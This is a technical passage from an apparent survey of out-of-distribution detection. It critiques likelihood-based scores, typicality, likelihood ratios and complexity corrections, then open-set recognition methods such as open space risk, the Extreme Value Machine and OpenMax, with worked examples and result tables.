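where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. F(x) is the share of known inputs below x, and its slope at x is p(x). The new density is therefore p(x)/p(x) = 1 at every input.

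| Input x | New value F(x) | Old density of known data | New density of known data | New density of wide unknown class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.176 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 − 3×10⁻¹⁶ | 2.5×10⁻¹⁵ | 1 | 4×10¹² |

A density threshold now accepts every input or none, so it cannot identify outliers. The wide unknown class is still easy to detect because its inputs cluster near 0 and 1. The new density of this class is q(x)/p(x), the likelihood ratio. Re-encoding divides both densities by the same slope, so their ratio does not change, but it can erase any ranking based on p alone.

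The same construction works for images if we transform each variable by its cumulative distribution given the variables before it. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that re-encoding can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, some invertible encoding gives each input x a density equal to s(x). For a single variable, the encoding is z = ∫ p(t)/s(t) dt.

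Fixing the feature distribution in advance does not prevent this. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of any two chosen inputs while leaving the distribution unchanged. Training a network so that its features follow a standard Gaussian therefore does not guarantee that unusual inputs will be far from the centre.

Their most concrete example uses pixel colours. Almost all the pixels in a picture are random shades of near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The near-black range of colours has a thousand times the volume of the white range, so near-black and white pixels have the same density. A perfect density model would therefore flag only the dark grey pixels, although most people would pick out the white ones as unusual.

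Nobody stores photographs as cumulative probabilities, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that ordinary encodings are arbitrary too, since manufacturers tune camera sensors for particular purposes, software adjusts brightness, and dataset builders shrink images. However, stored pixel values are whole numbers, and re-encoding a whole number does not change its probability. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs, although choices such as how to divide text into tokens can have similar effects. PixelCNN models discrete pixel values, and it also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The change of variables therefore shows that density can't guarantee detection, but does not fully explain PixelCNN's result.

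### Typical sets

A different defence of likelihood models is that an input can have a high density without being common. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre. But the squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 terms that each average 1, so the distance is close to √3072, or about 55. More than 99.9% of samples lie at a distance between 53 and 58. The density at the centre is about e^1536 times that of an ordinary sample, yet samples practically never fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume.

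The typical set contains inputs whose log density is close to the average. For a single input, the test accepts x if

|log p(x) + H| ≤ ε,

where H = −E[log p(X)] is the entropy of the known data and ε sets the tolerance. This rejects inputs with unusually high densities as well as those with unusually low ones. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) starts from the difference between the typical set and the high-density region, and argues that the failure of likelihood tests need not mean that the model itself is bad. Zhang and colleagues disagree with this explanation, which requires relevant unknown inputs to lie where the true density is high.

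Typicality is as vulnerable to re-encoding as density. After the cumulative mapping in the two-Gaussian example, log p is 0 for every input and H is also 0, so the test accepts every input, including the one at 10.

Li and colleagues raise the related problem that an input can be typical in one respect but not in another. In the Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the centre is atypical by its distance, but the average of its coordinates is zero, which is the expected value. The point whose coordinates are all 1 is at a typical distance from the centre, √3072, but its average is 55 standard deviations from the expected value. Choosing which quantity to test therefore means choosing which unknown inputs to look for.

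### High density with almost no probability

These models never generate house numbers, even though they assign them high densities. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found the same conflict in a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, which assigned lower likelihoods to images it had generated than to MNIST digits.

Their explanation is that probability is roughly density times volume, so a region can combine a very high density with almost no probability if it is thin enough. They illustrate this with a three-dimensional model that mixes two Gaussians. One represents known data and has weight 1−δ. It spreads with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third, like a flat disc. The other represents unknown data, has weight δ, and spreads by σ in only one direction, like a needle. The ratio of the densities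 at their centres is

p(needle)/p(disc) = δσ / ((1−δ)ε).

With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the density at the needle's centre is 100 times that at the disc's centre, but only one in a million of the model's samples comes from the needle. Training does little to correct such an error, because giving a share δ of the probability to the wrong region lowers the average log-likelihood of the training data by only about δ.

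The local intrinsic dimension (LID) at a point is the number of directions in which the data can vary around that point. It is two for the disc and one for the needle. In this example, the volume around each centre is proportional to ε³(σ/ε)^LID, so it shrinks sharply as LID falls. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its likelihood and LID are both high.

One way to estimate LID uses a diffusion model. It adds slight noise to x several times and records the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy to make it more probable. These directions point back towards the surface on which the data lie. If the input has d values and the matrix S(x) contains these directions as columns, then

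LID(x) ≈ d − rank S(x),

because the rank counts the independent ways of leaving the surface.

This account reconciles parts of both explanations. The model assigns the wrong density to house numbers, as Zhang and colleagues say, but the error involves so little probability that the model can be almost perfect by the usual measures. The account also explains why the failure occurs with simple unknown images and not complex ones. If unknown images varied in more directions than known ones, a high density would give them a lot of probability, and the model would generate them. Kirichenko and colleagues' findings help explain why the thin, dense region contains house numbers, whose local pixel patterns resemble those of the training data.

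The LID test also assumes that unknown inputs with high densities vary in fewer directions than known ones. This is plausible for house numbers given to a model trained on CIFAR-10, but not for a new kind of animal photographed in the same settings as the known animals.

### Ratios against a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that background statistics dominate the likelihood of an image. They train a second model, p_bg, to capture the background and use the score

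LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_bg(x).

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the likelihood ratio by assuming that an image consists of an independent background x_B and foreground x_F, so that p(x) = p(x_B)p(x_F). The background model is trained on noisy copies of the known images, on the assumption that noise damages the foreground more than the background. If both models fit the background equally well, its terms cancel and leave log p(x_F) − log p_bg(x_F). Ren and colleagues report much better detection with this ratio on both images and genetic sequences.

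Le Lan and Dinh favour likelihood ratios because re-encoding the data does not change them, but point out that the background model, p_bg, is an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio is the best possible score if unknown inputs follow p_bg. Training the background model on noisy copies of known inputs amounts to assuming that unknown inputs look like damaged versions of known ones.

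In the two-Gaussian example, suppose noise doubles the standard deviation of each known class in the background data. The ratio p(x)/p_bg(x) is then 1.8 at a class centre, 1.7 at 2.5 and about 8×10⁻¹¹ at 10. The detector would reject most inputs from the wide unknown class but accept those from the narrow one at 2.5, just as a density threshold does.

### Correcting for image complexity

Joan Serrà and colleagues proposed a correction in 2019 that needs no second trained model. They had noticed that likelihood closely tracks how simple an image is. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, give the corrected score as

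S(x) = −L(x) − c(x),

where L(x) is the log-likelihood in bits per dimension, c(x) is the size of the compressed image in the same units, and a high score means unknown. They used PNG, a common image format, for the compression.

The score is the number of bits the model uses to encode the image minus the number PNG uses. It is therefore another likelihood ratio, with PNG as the background model, and it assumes that unknown images are the ones PNG compresses well. PNG would have to use at least 1.075 fewer bits per dimension on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 to reverse their average ranking under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

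*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared these scores using a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives AUROCs for five of the paper's eight unknown datasets.

| Unknown images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
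| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Both corrections solve the original problem with MNIST, but each creates a new problem on inputs that the likelihood alone had detected almost perfectly. The complexity correction performs at chance on random noise because noise takes many bits to encode with either the model or PNG, so the two terms cancel. The comparison may understate how well the ratio can perform, since it comes from researchers proposing a rival method, who used a VAE where Ren and colleagues had used autoregressive models. Still, it is hard to choose between the two corrections without knowing what the unknown images will look like.

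### Density of learned features

If pixels are a poor encoding for detection, the features of a trained classifier might be better. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull score an input x by log p(φ(x)), where φ(x) is its feature vector and a diffusion model estimates the density. This would be the best possible score if unknown inputs were spread evenly over the feature space.

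They compared their scores with six established methods from OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks, using the same networks for all methods. The "noise density" in the table is the Gaussian density, without the volume term, of the noise vector to which the diffusion model maps the features. All figures are average AUROCs.

| Known data | Unknown data | Best of six methods | Feature density | Noise density |
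|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near OOD | 0.906 | 0.873 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | far OOD | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-100 | near OOD | 0.811 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| CIFAR-100 | far OOD | 0.829 | 0.794 | 0.781 |
| ImageNet-200 | near OOD | 0.837 | 0.522 | 0.591 |
| ImageNet-200 | far OOD | 0.939 | 0.638 | 0.711 |

This comparison is demanding because the best of the six methods varied from row to row. On CIFAR-10, both densities are competitive and neither shows the reversal found with pixels, but both are far behind on ImageNet-200.

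A third score did much better on ImageNet-200, at 0.809 for near OOD and 0.857 for far OOD. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the features under each of the classifier's five most likely classes, a softmax turns the five prediction errors into probabilities, and the score is the largest of these. This is closer to the maximum softmax probability than to a density, since it measures how clearly one known class fits better than the others, so the result is little evidence that feature density works.

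Järve and colleagues suggest that it may always be possible to find an encoding in which unknown inputs are evenly spread. This is possible in principle if q is positive everywhere. Applying Le Lan and Dinh's cumulative mapping to q instead of p makes the unknown inputs uniform, and the known density becomes p(x)/q(x). But constructing this encoding requires q, and the training data contain no samples from it.

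### When a worse density model detects better

If bad estimates cause the failures, better density models should detect unknown inputs better. Li and colleagues tested this in several ways and often found no improvement.

In the simplest case from Li and colleagues, known inputs come from N(0, 1), unknown inputs come from N(2, 1), and the model is N(μ, 1). When μ = 0, the model matches the distribution of known inputs exactly, and using its density as the score gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ to −2 makes the model much worse, lowering the average log-likelihood of known inputs by 2, but raises the AUROC to 0.921. This is practically the maximum for any score, and Li and colleagues note that detection is best as μ goes to minus infinity.

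The wrong model helps only because its error is in the direction away from the unknown class. With μ = 2, the model fits the known data exactly as badly as with μ = −2, but the AUROC falls to 0.145. Choosing the helpful error therefore requires knowing which side the unknown inputs lie on.

They also fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with one component per class and a covariance matrix estimated from the data. They gradually replaced that matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how features vary and correlate. At each step, the likelihood of known images fell and the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose.

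Real NVP flows gave a less regular result. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on CelebA's faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. The flows that assigned the lowest likelihoods to held-out faces did poorly. As that likelihood increased across flows, the AUROC rose up to a point and then fell.

A much more capable generator can also fail. Li and colleagues used the average noise-prediction error of the Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet, as the score. This score detected iNaturalist's plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. The model could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them. Low error therefore does not mean that an image resembles the training data as a whole. Kirichenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about flows.

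Of these tests, the one-dimensional case supports the view that density is the wrong quantity, because the model with μ = 0 has no estimation error and still falls short of the best score. Another of Li and colleagues' examples also supports it. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, from 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A perfect model of the breeds would give each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog would look more anomalous than every cat, which is useless for detecting other animals.

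The image experiments are inconclusive because they measure each model by its likelihood on known images, which barely depends on the density it assigns elsewhere. A flow can fit faces better while its density estimates for CIFAR-10 get worse, which would be the kind of error Zhang and colleagues describe. In the Gaussian mixture, the identity matrix also changes the weight of each feature direction, and Li and colleagues had already found that many directions are useless for detection.

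Järve and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their own comparison, that better density models generally detect better. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, their diffusion model scored 0.873, a single Gaussian 0.692, a Gaussian mixture 0.629, and a kernel estimate, which places a small bump of density at each training point, 0.596. But the single Gaussian's lead over the mixture doesn't fit their conclusion, because a mixture can normally fit data at least as well. On ImageNet-200, the single Gaussian beat all three other models. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a better fit to known data sometimes helps detection and sometimes hurts it, depending on the unknown data.

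### Tests that use more than one likelihood

Recent methods keep the generative model but use more of what it computes. Bomatter and colleagues use a continuous normalising flow, which turns an image into noise by following a smooth path. If the flow is accurate, a 32 × 32 colour image from a known class should become 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), tests whether an input's numbers fit that description.

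The first part of the test checks the distribution of the D values with the Anderson–Darling statistic,

S_AD = −D − Σᵢ ((2i−1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))],

where z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ are the values in order. It is large if their mean, spread or shape is wrong. The second part checks for correlations through the power spectrum, which measures how much of the variation occurs at each frequency:

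S_CV = standard deviation of the spectrum / mean of the spectrum.

This is about 1 for independent Gaussian noise and larger if the noise contains patterns. SITN converts each statistic to its rank among held-out known images and takes the higher of the two ranks. Those images also set the threshold, so an operator can choose what share of known inputs to reject without examples of unknown ones.

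The table gives AUROCs for flows trained on each of three datasets.

| Known | Unknown | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
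| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

SITN is best in five of the six rows and nearly ties for best in the other. Typicality corrects most of the reversal on SVHN, but it does worse than guessing on faces when CIFAR-10 is the known dataset, because the likelihoods of the two datasets overlap and those of the faces are more concentrated. The complexity correction fails badly for the flow trained on faces, a case that Serrà and colleagues did not report.

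The test assumes that unknown images turn into noise with the wrong distribution or with visible patterns. It also depends on the encoding, because rotating the noise vectors would leave a standard Gaussian unchanged but alter both statistics. Large areas of plain background remain visible in the noise even for known images, the CIFAR-10 photographs, so SITN wrongly flags some of them. It also separates JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 photographs from the originals with an AUROC of 0.97. This is a drawback for detecting unknown classes, because compression doesn't change a photograph's class, although Bomatter and colleagues count it as a success.

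Small choices in preparing the images can determine the results of such comparisons. Bomatter and colleagues cite DiffPath, a 2024 method by Heng, Thiery and Soh that measures how fast an image changes and how sharply its path curves as a diffusion model turns it into noise. Its AUROC for telling CelebA from CIFAR-10 was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the lower-resolution images to match the others, but 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. The near-perfect score came from the blur that enlarging introduces.

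DISC, a method by Jaziri and colleagues, adds noise to an image at several levels, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and compares the noisy and restored versions by pixel error, structure, texture and other measures. An isolation forest, which detects outliers by how quickly random splits separate them from other points, then turns these measurements into an anomaly score. With ImageNet as the known data, DISC's average AUROC was 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best classifier-based score they tested. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it was 0.826, slightly below the Mahalanobis distance at 0.842.

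They argue that a single score is bound to confuse different kinds of unknown input, and extend Zhang and colleagues' proof to support this. But the isolation forest also outputs a single score, so the proof applies to their detector too. The longer list is more useful for identifying the type of shift. Given this list, a small network trained on labelled examples of each type identified the type correctly 62% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 34% when given the outputs of all the classifier-based detectors. On CIFAR-10, both figures were about 71%. This training requires examples of the unknown inputs, and some of the types, such as mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs, contain no new class.

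Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test whole batches of inputs. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over many variables out of simpler distributions over a few, and can compute the likelihood of each part exactly. Their test averages these partial likelihoods over a batch and measures the distance

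‖μ_P − μ_Q‖,

where μ_P is the average the circuit predicts for known data and μ_Q is the average in the batch. It assumes that an unknown class changes at least one of these averages. The circuit also supplies the threshold, so the test needs no held-out known data. It can reveal that a batch no longer matches the training distribution, but not which of its inputs belong to a new class.

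## The view that the region a classifier accepts must be bounded

The corrections to likelihood all rely on assumptions about what unknown inputs look like. Walter Scheirer, Terrance Boult and their colleagues tried to assume less. They argued that unknown inputs may lie anywhere, so a classifier should accept inputs only from a limited region around its training data.

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues argued against the linear support vector machine (SVM). It divides the input space with a plane and gives every input on one side the same label, however far that input is from any training example. In their illustration, the plane separates dogs from frogs and birds, so the SVM labels a raccoon as a dog even though it falls far beyond the dogs on their side of the plane. Widening the margin does not help, because the margin affects only the space between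 known classes.

### Measuring open space risk

Let O be the open space, far from the training data, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier accepts x as a known class and 0 if it does not. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x)dx / ∫_S f(x)dx.

This is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space. The denominator is the volume of everything the classifier accepts inside the ball, including the part near the training data. Geng and colleagues use the same version in their survey.

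Scheirer and colleagues justify the use of volume by the principle of indifference, arguing that all labels should be equally likely far from known data because there is no reason to prefer one to another. They present the formula as only one possible definition.

The formula also needs a rule for what counts as far. In *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015), Bendale and Boult drew a small ball of radius r around every training example and defined open space as the rest of S. In the two-Gaussian example, suppose S is [−50, 50] and the training examples run from −4.5 to 4.5 with no gap wider than 1. With r = 0.5, the balls cover [−5, 5], and the rest of S is open space.

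A logistic classifier gives every input one of the two labels, so it accepts the whole line. Of the 100 units inside S, 90 are open space, so the risk is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as S grows. A detector that requires p(x) ≥ 0.001 accepts about [−5.25, 5.25]. Only 0.5 of those 10.5 units are open space, so the risk is about 0.05, however large S is.

Open space risk differs from an error rate because it excludes unknown inputs accepted inside [−5, 5]. The density threshold accepts 10.5% of inputs from the wide unknown class, but only about one in twenty of those accepted inputs lies outside that interval, in open space.

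Rejecting everything would avoid the risk entirely, so the training objective also includes the error on training data, R_E:

minimise R_O(f) + λ_r R_E(f),

where the constant λ_r sets the balance. Suppose the classifier in the example accepts an interval [−a, a], and R_E is the share of known inputs it rejects. Widening the interval as far as a = 5 adds no open space risk. Just beyond 5, each further unit adds risk at a rate of 0.2 and recovers known inputs at a rate of only 0.0044. Unless λ_r is above 45, the best choice is therefore exactly a = 5. In this case the objective just returns the border that the modeller drew when choosing r.

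### From a half-space to a slab

The first method built on this idea was the 1-vs-Set machine. It starts from a linear SVM for one class, adds a second plane parallel to the first, and accepts only the slab between them. It then moves both planes to balance training error against a risk term designed for slabs, which Geng and colleagues give as

R_O = (δ_Ω − δ_A)/δ⁺ + δ⁺/(δ_Ω − δ_A) + p_A ω_A + p_Ω ω_Ω.

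Here δ_A and δ_Ω are the positions of the two planes, and δ⁺ is the separation needed to contain all the examples of the class. The first two terms add up to t + 1/t, where t is the slab's width divided by δ⁺. This sum is smallest at t = 1, so the formula penalises slabs that are wider or narrower than the class. The last two terms let the user weight the margins at each plane.

Scheirer and colleagues tested the machine on object recognition and face matching, and reported better results than with ordinary one-class and binary SVMs.

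But a slab is bounded in only one direction, so in two dimensions it is an infinite strip. A strip 10 units wide through the centre of a disc of radius 50 covers about 1,000 square units, much less than the roughly 3,900 in half the disc. However, the strip's area keeps growing with the disc while the known territory stays the same size, so by the general definition the slab's open space risk still approaches 1.

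### Probabilities that fall with distance

In 2014, Scheirer and colleagues gave the name compact abating probability (CAP) to models whose class probabilities fall with distance from known data. A simple example is

M(x) = exp(−distance from x to the nearest training example of the class).

A classifier that requires M(x) ≥ 0.5 accepts only inputs within a distance of 0.69 of a training example, so the region it accepts is a finite union of balls. Raising the threshold shrinks the balls.

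Bendale and Boult extended this to weighted sums of η such models, with weights between 0 and 1. They proved that some threshold keeps the open space risk of the sum below any chosen level. Their proof uses the smallest of the models' individual thresholds, which can be too low because two outputs just below it can add up to more than it. Using η times the largest individual threshold fixes the proof, since the sum can exceed that only if at least one model exceeds its own threshold. Bendale and Boult also warn that a classifier with zero open space risk may have little or no ability to generalise.

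Many familiar models have a bounded accepted region without any special design. Whether the region is bounded depends on the value of the score far from the training data.

| Model and rule for accepting an input | Far from the training data | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture or kernel density, p(x) above a threshold | p(x) falls to zero | Bounded |
| SVM with a radial kernel and negative bias, score above zero | Score approaches the bias | Bounded |
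| SVM with a radial kernel and positive bias, score above zero | Score approaches the bias | Unbounded |
| Linear SVM, score above zero | Score grows in half of all directions | Unbounded |
| Logistic regression, class probability above a threshold | Probability approaches 1 in almost every direction | Unbounded |
| Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, class probability from Bayes' rule above a threshold | Same as logistic regression | Unbounded |

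An SVM with a radial kernel has the score

h(x) = Σᵢ yᵢαᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b,

where yᵢ is 1 for the class of interest and −1 for the others, αᵢ is a weight, and K is a bump centred on the training example xᵢ. Far from all the examples every bump is close to zero, which leaves only the bias b. With two known classes, the SVM for one is the negative of the SVM for the other, so at most one of the classes can have a negative bias.

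A generative classifier can still accept inputs far from the training data, as the last row of the table shows, because Bayes' rule divides out the falling density. Bendale and Boult make the same objection to classifiers that turn distances from class averages into probabilities with a softmax.

### Using the extremes to set the boundary

The rate at which the probability falls must still be set. The examples near the edge of a class are the most relevant for setting it, and extreme value theory describes how such examples behave. By the Fisher–Tippett theorem, if the largest of n independent values, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution that is not a single point, that distribution belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull family. The theorem also applies to smallest values, with the signs reversed. Distances cannot be negative, which leads to the Weibull family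 for the smallest distances.

For example, if n points are drawn independently and uniformly at random from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the probability that none lies within r of the centre is (1 − r^d)^n, or about exp(−n·r^d) when n is large. The distance from the centre to the nearest point therefore approximately follows a Weibull distribution with shape d.

Jain, Scheirer and Boult, in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, applied the theory to SVM scores. They wanted to avoid two kinds of failure. A one-class SVM, trained only on the class of interest, rejects distant inputs but may accept examples of other known classes. A binary SVM separates the known classes well but may accept distant unknown inputs. Their method, the P_I-SVM, keeps the binary SVM and recalibrates its score using only examples of the class of interest. It takes the positive scores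 closest to zero and fits a Weibull distribution to them. The number of scores it uses is 1.5 times the number of examples from that class that support the boundary. An input with score s then has a probability of inclusion

P_I = 1 − exp(−((s − τ)/λ)^κ),

where τ, λ and κ are the fitted location, scale and shape. The method multiplies P_I by the frequency of the class and rejects the input if the result is below a threshold for every class. It never divides by the sum over known classes, because that would bring back the closed-set assumption.

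On MNIST digits, an ordinary SVM had about 98% accuracy when trained on all ten digits. Jain and colleagues found that its accuracy fell sharply when they trained it on six digits and tested it on ten, even with a threshold for rejecting uncertain inputs. The P_I-SVM's accuracy fell less. However, its probability depends only on the SVM score, which approaches the bias far from the data. If the bias is high enough to pass the threshold, the accepted region is still unbounded.

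The W-SVM, from the 2014 paper on CAP models, deals with this by adding a one-class SVM, which first rules out inputs far from the class. For the remaining inputs, the W-SVM uses extreme value theory to convert the binary SVM's score into two probabilities, one that the input belongs with the examples of the class and one that it does not belong with the known negatives. It accepts the input only if the product of the two is high enough. UCCS describes the W-SVM as generally more accurate than the P_I-SVM but says it takes more computation to run.

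### The Extreme Value Machine

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, dropped the SVM and applied extreme value theory to distances between training examples. For each example xᵢ, their method finds the nearest examples of other known classes and halves the distances to them. A Weibull fit to these half-distances gives a scale λᵢ and a shape κᵢ. The probability that a new input x belongs with xᵢ is

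Ψᵢ(x) = exp(−(‖x − xᵢ‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ).

The score for a class is the largest Ψᵢ among its examples, and the machine rejects an input whose best score is below a threshold. To save memory, it drops examples that others in the same class already cover.

On a dataset of 26 letters, with 15 known during training, the machine was about as accurate as the W-SVM and kept fewer than half the training points. In a test on ImageNet that gradually added known classes, it did much better than Nearest Non-Outlier, an earlier method by Bendale and Boult that thresholds distances from class averages.

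The statistical guarantee that Rudd and colleagues present for the Weibull form concerns distances to other known classes and contains no information about unknown ones. In the two-Gaussian example with 500 training examples per class, the rightmost examples of the left class lie near 1, so the smallest half-distance for a right-class example at 5 is about 2. That example still gives a substantial probability to an input at 7. If the class centres are moved to −20 and 20 without changing their spread, the outermost right-class example is near 23, its smallest half-distance is about 20, and the accepted region extends to about 43. The boundary is much looser, although the right class is no more varied.

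The theory also does not specify how many near neighbours to include in the fit. Rudd and colleagues chose the number by holding out some known classes and treating them as unknown. For ImageNet they used 33,998 neighbours, about half the training examples, a number they call surprising for a method based on extremes. The Fisher–Tippett theorem describes the single smallest distance across repeated samples, so it gives little support for fitting a Weibull to half of one sample.

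Their ImageNet results also depended on the distance measure. Euclidean distance between features worked poorly, so they used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two feature vectors. A feature vector that points the same way as a training example's but is a thousand times longer then counts as identical to it, so the accepted region becomes a set of unbounded cones.

### OpenMax

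OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, brought the same ideas to deep networks. It replaces the softmax after training and adds an output for "unknown". The preparation needs only the network's logits on its training data:

1. For each class j, average the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classifies correctly. Call the average μ_j.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from μ_j, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Let F_j be its cumulative distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 with distance.

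For a new input with logits v(x), the procedure is then:

3. Take the α classes with the largest logits. For the class j ranked i-th, compute the weight ω_j = 1 − ((α−i)/α)·F_j(‖v(x) − μ_j‖). All other classes have a weight of 1.
4. Replace each logit v_j by ω_j·v_j, and give the unknown class the total that this removes, Σⱼ v_j(1 − ω_j).
5. Apply a softmax to all the revised scores. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

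Step 3 of the printed algorithm has an exponential where F_j should be, but the accompanying text makes clear that the Weibull cumulative distribution is intended.

In the network for aeroplanes, cats and trucks, an input with logits 2, 5 and 1 has a softmax probability of 0.94 for "cat". If α = 3, and F is 0.9 for the input's distance from the average cat and 1 for its distance from the average aeroplane, OpenMax lowers the cat logit from 5 to 2 and the aeroplane logit from 2 to 1.33. The truck logit stays at 1. The unknown class gets a logit of 3.67, the total removed from the other two. Its probability is then 0.74, against 0.14 for "cat", so OpenMax rejects an input that the softmax would have accepted with confidence.

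Bendale and Boult state a theorem that OpenMax limits open space risk in the space of logits. Their proof relies on 1 − F_j falling with distance, but the procedure as printed also needs the largest logits to be positive. If the logits are −100, −200 and −300, α is 3, and F is 1 for every class, the revised logits are −33, −133 and −300, and the unknown class gets −133. OpenMax then accepts the input with near certainty. It also accepts inputs whose logits are larger multiples of these, which are even further from the data. This failure may seldom matter in practice, since a network whose logits average zero always has a largest logit of at least zero.

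The use of extreme value theory is also looser here than in the Extreme Value Machine. The distribution of the largest distances approaches a reversed Weibull only when distances have an upper limit. If the logits of a class were Gaussian, it would approach a Gumbel instead. The distances are also partly arbitrary. Adding the same number c to all 1,000 logits of an ImageNet network moves the logit vector by about 32·|c| without changing the class probabilities.

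### OpenMax on ImageNet

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network with about 57% accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their test set had 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from 360 classes in an earlier version of the ImageNet competition, and 15,000 "fooling" images. Other researchers had generated the fooling images, which look like nothing recognisable, so that networks would classify them with very high confidence.

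They measured success with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. OpenMax reached 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-Set machine on the same network's outputs. It handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and its gain over the unmodified network was 12.3 points.

Half of the unknown images were fooling images, which are especially hard for a softmax threshold to reject and which OpenMax handled very well. The overall gain is therefore weak evidence that OpenMax is better at detecting new classes of ordinary photographs. Bendale and Boult expected it to miss some of these. For example, an unfamiliar kind of shark might produce logits too close to those of a known shark for OpenMax to reject it. They also found that OpenMax often rejected images from known classes when they contained several objects,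 such as a lizard and a jeep, and so were ambiguous.

Although the Weibull fit uses only known data, they suggested using some unknown images to choose α, ε and the number of distances. Later variants of OpenMax added generated examples of unknown classes to the training data.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2026 comparison of up to 11 scores on five datasets, described below, OpenMax was not the best on any dataset.

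### Unknown classes inside the boundary

A bound protects against unknown inputs that are far from the training data, but an unknown class may lie inside the accepted region. In the two-Gaussian example, a detector that accepts exactly [−5, 5] has no open space risk, but it accepts nearly every input from the narrow unknown class around 2.5. Shrinking the region enough to exclude that class would exclude many known inputs too, and nothing in the training data would suggest doing so. The dogs that Li and colleagues' network confused with cats are a real example of this problem.

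### Bounded in one space but not in another

Volume, like density, depends on how inputs are encoded. If the inputs in the two-Gaussian example are again re-encoded as F(x), the share of known inputs below x, the known territory [−5, 5] takes up 99.87% of the interval from 0 to 1. The logistic classifier makes the same decisions as before, accepting every input, but its open space risk drops from 0.9 to 0.0013.

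Open space risk also depends on the number of dimensions. In one dimension, extending the accepted region 5% beyond the known territory gives a risk of about 0.05. If both regions are balls in 100 dimensions, the same 5% increase in radius gives a risk of 0.99, because almost all of the larger ball's volume lies near its surface. A risk of 0.99 can therefore mean a loose boundary in few dimensions or a tight one in many.

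Bendale and Boult argue that, for deep networks, researchers should measure open space in the network's internal representation rather than in pixel space. One of their reasons is that a tiny change to an image's pixels can completely change its classification. Pixel values are limited, so any region of images is already bounded in pixel space.

But bounding the accepted features does not always bound the accepted inputs. Suppose a network's only feature is tanh(x), which levels off at 1 for large x. At x = 2, the centre of the right-hand class, the feature is 0.964. A detector that accepts features within 0.05 of this value accepts every input above about 1.55, however large.

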